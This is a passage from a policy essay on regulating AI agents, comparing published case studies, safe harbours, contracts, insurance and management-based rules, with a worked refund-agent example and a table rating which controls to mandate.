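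This is a strong case against laws that prescribe a particular control, but a much weaker one against duties to test an agent, report serious failures or compensate victims, because those duties do not depend on which model a firm uses. It also does not explain why a careless firm would read the examples. The firms that learned fastest from the 2026 incidents were among the richest and most closely watched in the industry.

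Examples may also be slow to appear, since somebody has to write them and be willing to include the embarrassing parts. When Irregular published its account, it promised a paper on how to run such tests safely but gave no publication date.

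## How can examples and binding rules be combined?

An example can gain legal force even if no new statute requires anyone to follow it. Judges, insurers, customers and supervisors all need some idea of what a careful firm does, and a published example can give them one. Governments can also write a rule that lets each firm choose its controls, then use examples to show what an adequate choice looks like.

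### How an example gains force

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The judge, Hand (1932), explains in *The T. J. Hooper* that the tugs lacked radio receivers that could have warned their crews to take shelter. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but added that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what care requires (passage reproduced in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). He found that the company with radios was right and the others were "too slack", and held the tugs liable.

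A customer whose data an AI agent had leaked could use a regulator's case study in the same way, as evidence that a precaution was available and that another firm thought it necessary. This argument would work even if the defendant had never read the case study, so it can reach firms that ignore regulators' publications. But Hand also found that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that the tugs would have received the forecast with one. Most published accounts of agents' controls give no error rates, so they would be weaker evidence than Hand had about the radios. This approach also depends on someone noticing the harm and suing.

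Safe harbours instead reward firms that follow a named framework. Ohio passed one for cybersecurity in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business has a defence to certain lawsuits over a data breach if it maintains and follows a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard that American defence contractors must meet. The programme can reflect the firm's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

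The defence may be hard to use. The law firm Vorys warns in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that a firm may struggle to prove that it conforms, because many of the frameworks have no standard certification process. A framework for agents would have the same problem unless someone first wrote criteria that a court could apply. IMDA's framework does not yet provide such criteria, since it uses the wording "should consider" and sets no pass mark. Safe harbours also disadvantage victims, who may lose their claim if a breach happens despite the firm's good programme.

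The safe harbour in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* seems to protect a defendant only if it discovers its own violation. It can do so through feedback, testing or state agencies' guidelines. It can also do so through an internal review if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarises the safe harbour as protecting a defendant that substantially complies with such a framework. But on this reading of the text, a firm that followed the framework and first learned of the problem from the attorney general would not qualify. The drafting is awkward enough that a court may have to settle the point.

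The Texas defence also gives careless firms little reason to improve, because the law's bans depend on intent and so seldom apply to them. If a firm does break a ban, only the attorney general can sue under the law, and only after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. The defence does not apply to claims under other laws. Texas relied on consumer protection laws when it sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harmful advice from its chatbot, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

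Contracts can turn an example into a duty more quickly than legislation can. A large retailer could copy a published control into its terms, requiring every supplier of AI agents to keep logs and give notice before replacing a model, and could then claim against a supplier for a breach. A corner shop that buys the same agent on standard terms can't demand this, although it benefits if the supplier makes the change for everyone. Government departments are often large enough to insist, and some British government contracts already require Cyber Essentials.

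An insurer can also make a control a condition of cover. For example, it might insure a firm against mistaken payments only if the agent has a daily limit. Because the insurer pays when the limit fails, it has a reason to check the limit. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that the EPA experimented with outside auditors for chemical safety, including insurers' own loss-prevention engineers. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers, and it loses nothing if a screening agent unfairly rejects a job applicant who never sues.

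Supervisors have the most direct influence, because they can ask a licensed firm to explain itself at any time. Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* says a model risk statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has "enforcement bite" although it is not a new AI rule. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models and have them independently validated. The FCA has no direct equivalent and relies on its mix of general duties and examples. Singapore's framework may move the same way. In *Singapore´s Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Weingarten (2026) expects that such voluntary guidance may shape what supervisors ask for.

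### Rules that nobody voted for

Firms can fairly object that this process creates rules without the usual protections. A regulator that proposes a rule normally publishes a draft, invites comments and makes a decision open to challenge. A case study may feature a firm that a few officials chose because they happened to know it. In April 2026 the FCA published findings on technology risks from its work with about 140 firms and said it was adding no regulatory expectations, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). A cautious compliance officer would probably still expect a supervisor to ask about those findings.

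The strength of the objection depends on who applies the example. The tugs' owner had a trial and an appeal, and could have argued that radios were unreliable. Legislators voted for the safe harbours in Ohio and Texas, and no firm has to use them. A supplier that dislikes one customer's terms can look for another customer. The objection is strongest against supervisors, because a firm that depends on its licence seldom wants to argue with the body that can revoke it.

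American food regulation provides a partial model. The Food and Drug Administration publishes detailed guidance alongside its binding rules and lets processors use other measures that are equally safe. But a processor that departs from the guidance must show scientifically that its method is adequate. Large companies can pay for that work, but small ones will usually find it cheaper to copy the guidance. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such guidance may become binding in practice and remove the flexibility the law allows.

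Supervisors could reduce this risk by naming the legal duty behind each example and accepting a firm's own test results as justification for a different approach. They should also consult before treating any example as the normal way to comply. Consulting would slow them down, but only for the few examples they intend to rely on.

### Rules that require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer compare management-based rules, which make firms assess their own risks and choose their own controls, with two older kinds of regulation. A technology-based rule specifies equipment or steps and works best when firms resemble each other and their methods change slowly. A performance-based rule specifies a result and works best when the regulator can measure that result cheaply. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds, because firms know more about their own risks than inspectors do.

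Agents that handle varied work fit that description fairly well, because the right control depends on the model and its tools, and both change quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025) make this argument for AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which suit a known route, and management-based rules to a leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold it. They accept that a performance test can still suit a narrow use, such as AI-assisted brakes in a car.

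Food safety is the most detailed precedent. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a meat or fish processor examines each stage of production for hazards and picks the points where it can control them. It sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it. If a batch breaches the limit, the processor must find and remove the cause and keep unsafe products off the market. Inspectors can examine the plan and the records.

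Early compliance was poor. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. Three years after the FDA's rules for fish took effect, most processors still had inadequate plans. The FDA visited them once a year, and in about half of its inspections the production line it had chosen was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork.

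Yet the USDA found that salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and recorded cases of seven bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are only before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. The evidence from chemical safety is weaker still, because damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, a period that began five years before OSHA adopted its rule in 1992.

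Pollution data allow a better test, because only 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under these rules cut their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes can affect releases.

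This is more encouraging than the record of Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than comparable non-members. The state rules applied to firms that would not have volunteered, and some required surprisingly little. Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan and have an authorised planner certify it, but did not require them to carry it out. Being required to look may have been enough for some managers to find cheap improvements they had never searched for.

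Factories and food plants differ from software, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about agents. Judging a plan also takes more skill than judging a piece of equipment. Officials in the USDA's two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. If a regulator had to approve each plan for an AI agent in advance, a firm could replace the model several times before the regulator reviewed the first plan.

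### One refund agent under three regimes

Suppose an online clothes shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The shop receives 2,000 requests a month, 1,900 for £40 and 100 for £200. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either pays or refuses.

With examples alone, the regulator publishes an account of a larger retailer whose staff approve every refund above £100. The shop may copy the practice, adapt it or never see the account. Nobody checks what the shop does, but existing consumer law still applies if the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund.

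Under a detailed rule, every retailer with a refund agent must have a person approve refunds above £100. An inspector can pick twenty large refunds and ask who approved each one, which might take an hour. But the shop's staff would see only 100 of the 2,000 requests. A jeweller would have to check nearly every refund, while a shop selling socks would check none. The threshold also protects only the retailer's money, because requests the agent wrongly refuses never reach the approval step.

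Under a management-based rule, the shop has to write down what could go wrong, including wrongful refusals, and set its own limits. It might cap refunds at £100 each without approval and £300 a year per customer, and send a sample of refusals to an employee. It must also log each decision and report serious incidents. The regulator publishes the larger retailer's approach as an example, which the shop can follow or replace with one that suits it better. An inspector would check the logs against the written limits, and a sample of the logs against the bank's records.

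The three regimes differ most when the model changes. Suppose the old model decides 1% of the small requests wrongly and its replacement decides 6% wrongly. Mistakes rise from 19 to 114 a month, all below the £100 threshold, so the shop would still fully comply with the detailed rule. The case study wouldn't help either unless it mentioned retesting.

A management-based rule can treat a new model as a change that requires a fresh assessment. OSHA's chemical safety rule similarly requires firms to update their procedures when a process or technology changes. The shop could run both models on 300 old requests whose correct answers it knows. It would expect about three mistakes from the old model and 18 from the new one, a difference large enough to notice before any customer is harmed.

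| | Examples only | Detailed rule | Management-based rule with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Retailers that choose to follow the example | Every retailer with a refund agent | Every retailer with a refund agent, with simpler plans for small shops |
| What does the regulator check? | Nothing | Whether a person approved each refund above £100 | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and whether the limits, logs and incident reports match what happened |
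| What happens when the model is replaced? | Nothing, unless the retailer decides to retest | The same threshold applies and no new test is due | The retailer must retest the agent and revise its limits |

The management-based rule works only if the shop knows the model has changed. Many small firms rent an agent from a provider that can replace the model overnight, so the rule would also have to require providers to give notice. Firms could still write poor plans, and some would buy the same plan as other firms from a consultant. A provider could reduce the burden by supplying the logs and a set of test requests with the product, which would help the weakest shops more than a long guide to risk assessment.

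Inspectors would need to choose their visits carefully. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that where outside audits are voluntary, a regulator can concentrate on firms that decline them, assuming that those firms pose higher risks. But careful factories also stayed out of Performance Track. Inspectors might therefore visit a retailer without an audit sooner, but without presuming that it has broken the rules.

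### Which controls should be mandatory?

A management-based rule can still set some specific requirements for the firm. Britain's device law made only part of a longer voluntary code compulsory, and lawmakers could likewise choose a few controls to require for agents. A control is a good candidate for a fixed duty if people broadly agree on what it should contain, an inspector can check it easily, it protects people outside the firm, and its content will stay sensible for several years. The ratings below are judgements, and people who know more about a particular industry may reasonably disagree with them.

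| Control | Agreement on content | Ease of checking | Harm to third parties if absent | Slowness to change | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | High | Fairly high | High | High | Mandate now |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Medium | High | High | Mandate now, with a clear definition |
| Least-privilege access | High in principle, low in detail | Medium | High | Medium | Require a written justification |
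| Human approval | Low | High on paper, low in practice | Varies | Low | Leave mostly to firms' plans and examples |
| Agent identity | High for telling people, low for technical formats | High | High | Mixed | Mandate disclosure, and wait for standards on formats |

**Logging** is the easiest case. A rule could require a record of each action, the tool and model version the agent used, and any human approval, without fixing a file format. An inspector can quickly see whether the records exist, though checking that they are complete is harder. Without logs, neither the firm nor an injured customer can work out what happened, even if the agent uses a newer model.

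People agree less about **incident reporting**, because a "serious" incident could mean anything from a wrong refund to a break-in at another company. If lawmakers defined incidents by their consequences, such as money lost, personal data exposed or someone else's system entered, they would not have to rewrite the definition for each new kind of agent. The case for a duty to report is strong because victims may not know that anything has happened. The duty's main weakness is that firms can most easily hide the problems that only they can see. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for firms that promptly report their own failures, much as Texas protects some defendants that discover a violation themselves. Those firms would still have to compensate victims.

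Least-privilege access means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Almost everyone endorses the principle, but it has no single correct setting. An inspector who sees that a refund agent can read supplier contracts may not know whether there is a good reason for it. A firm should therefore have to list and explain each permission. Examples are useful because a small retailer can compare its list with one from a similar shop.

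Human approval scores badly as a binding duty because people disagree about which actions need it, and a recorded approval does not prove that anyone was paying attention. Coglianese and Crum describe a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to identify her as one. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone. A narrow duty may still make sense for actions that are both serious and irreversible, such as closing someone's account, if the firm must also test its approvers.

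Agent identity covers two things. The first is telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which EU law already requires and an outsider can check by starting a conversation. The second is a technical credential that lets a bank's or website's computer recognise an agent and whom it acts for. The credential would help outsiders more than the firm that pays for it, which is a reason not to rely on firms to adopt it voluntarily. But no format has become standard yet, so a law that picked one now could leave everyone with the wrong system. Banks could first require a credential in their contracts, and lawmakers could then adopt whichever format proves workable.

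### Making showcases more informative

The incident reports would also improve the showcases, because a regulator would no longer depend on volunteers to admit their mistakes. It could remove the names and publish what went wrong, how the firm discovered it and what the repair cost. For voluntary tests, regulators can promise to publish the results before anyone knows what they are. The FCA (2025) committed to an evaluation report on AI Live Testing before the first firms began. If regulators also committed to publishing error rates, including those of tests that firms abandoned, it would be harder to leave out embarrassing cases.

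A regulator should also check the main claims in a case study and list what it checked. For the refund agent, an official could ask to see the limits on screen, submit ten false requests and compare a week of logs with the payments. If this took two working days per case, thirteen cases would take 26. The published note might read "limits seen in operation, savings not checked". A buyer would learn much more from that than from a general disclaimer, and the featured firm would find it harder to present the case study as a certificate.

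Every case study needs an expiry rule as well as a date and a model version. Ohio's safe harbour gives firms a year to follow a revised framework, but a year is probably too long for a case study about an agent. A regulator could review each one after six months, or sooner if the featured firm replaces the model. It should archive retired cases and record why they were retired, because another firm may learn from a control that stopped working, and a court may need to know what advice was current when an accident happened.

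Finally, regulators need to hear from firms that don't appear in case studies. Shackelford et al. worked with Indiana's attorney general to survey organisations across the state about cybersecurity, so a public authority can do this without running a certification scheme. A survey of firms that use agents could show which problems the next case studies should address. For example, if most small shops had never changed their refund agent's default settings, a case study of a large retailer's approval team would be of little use to them.
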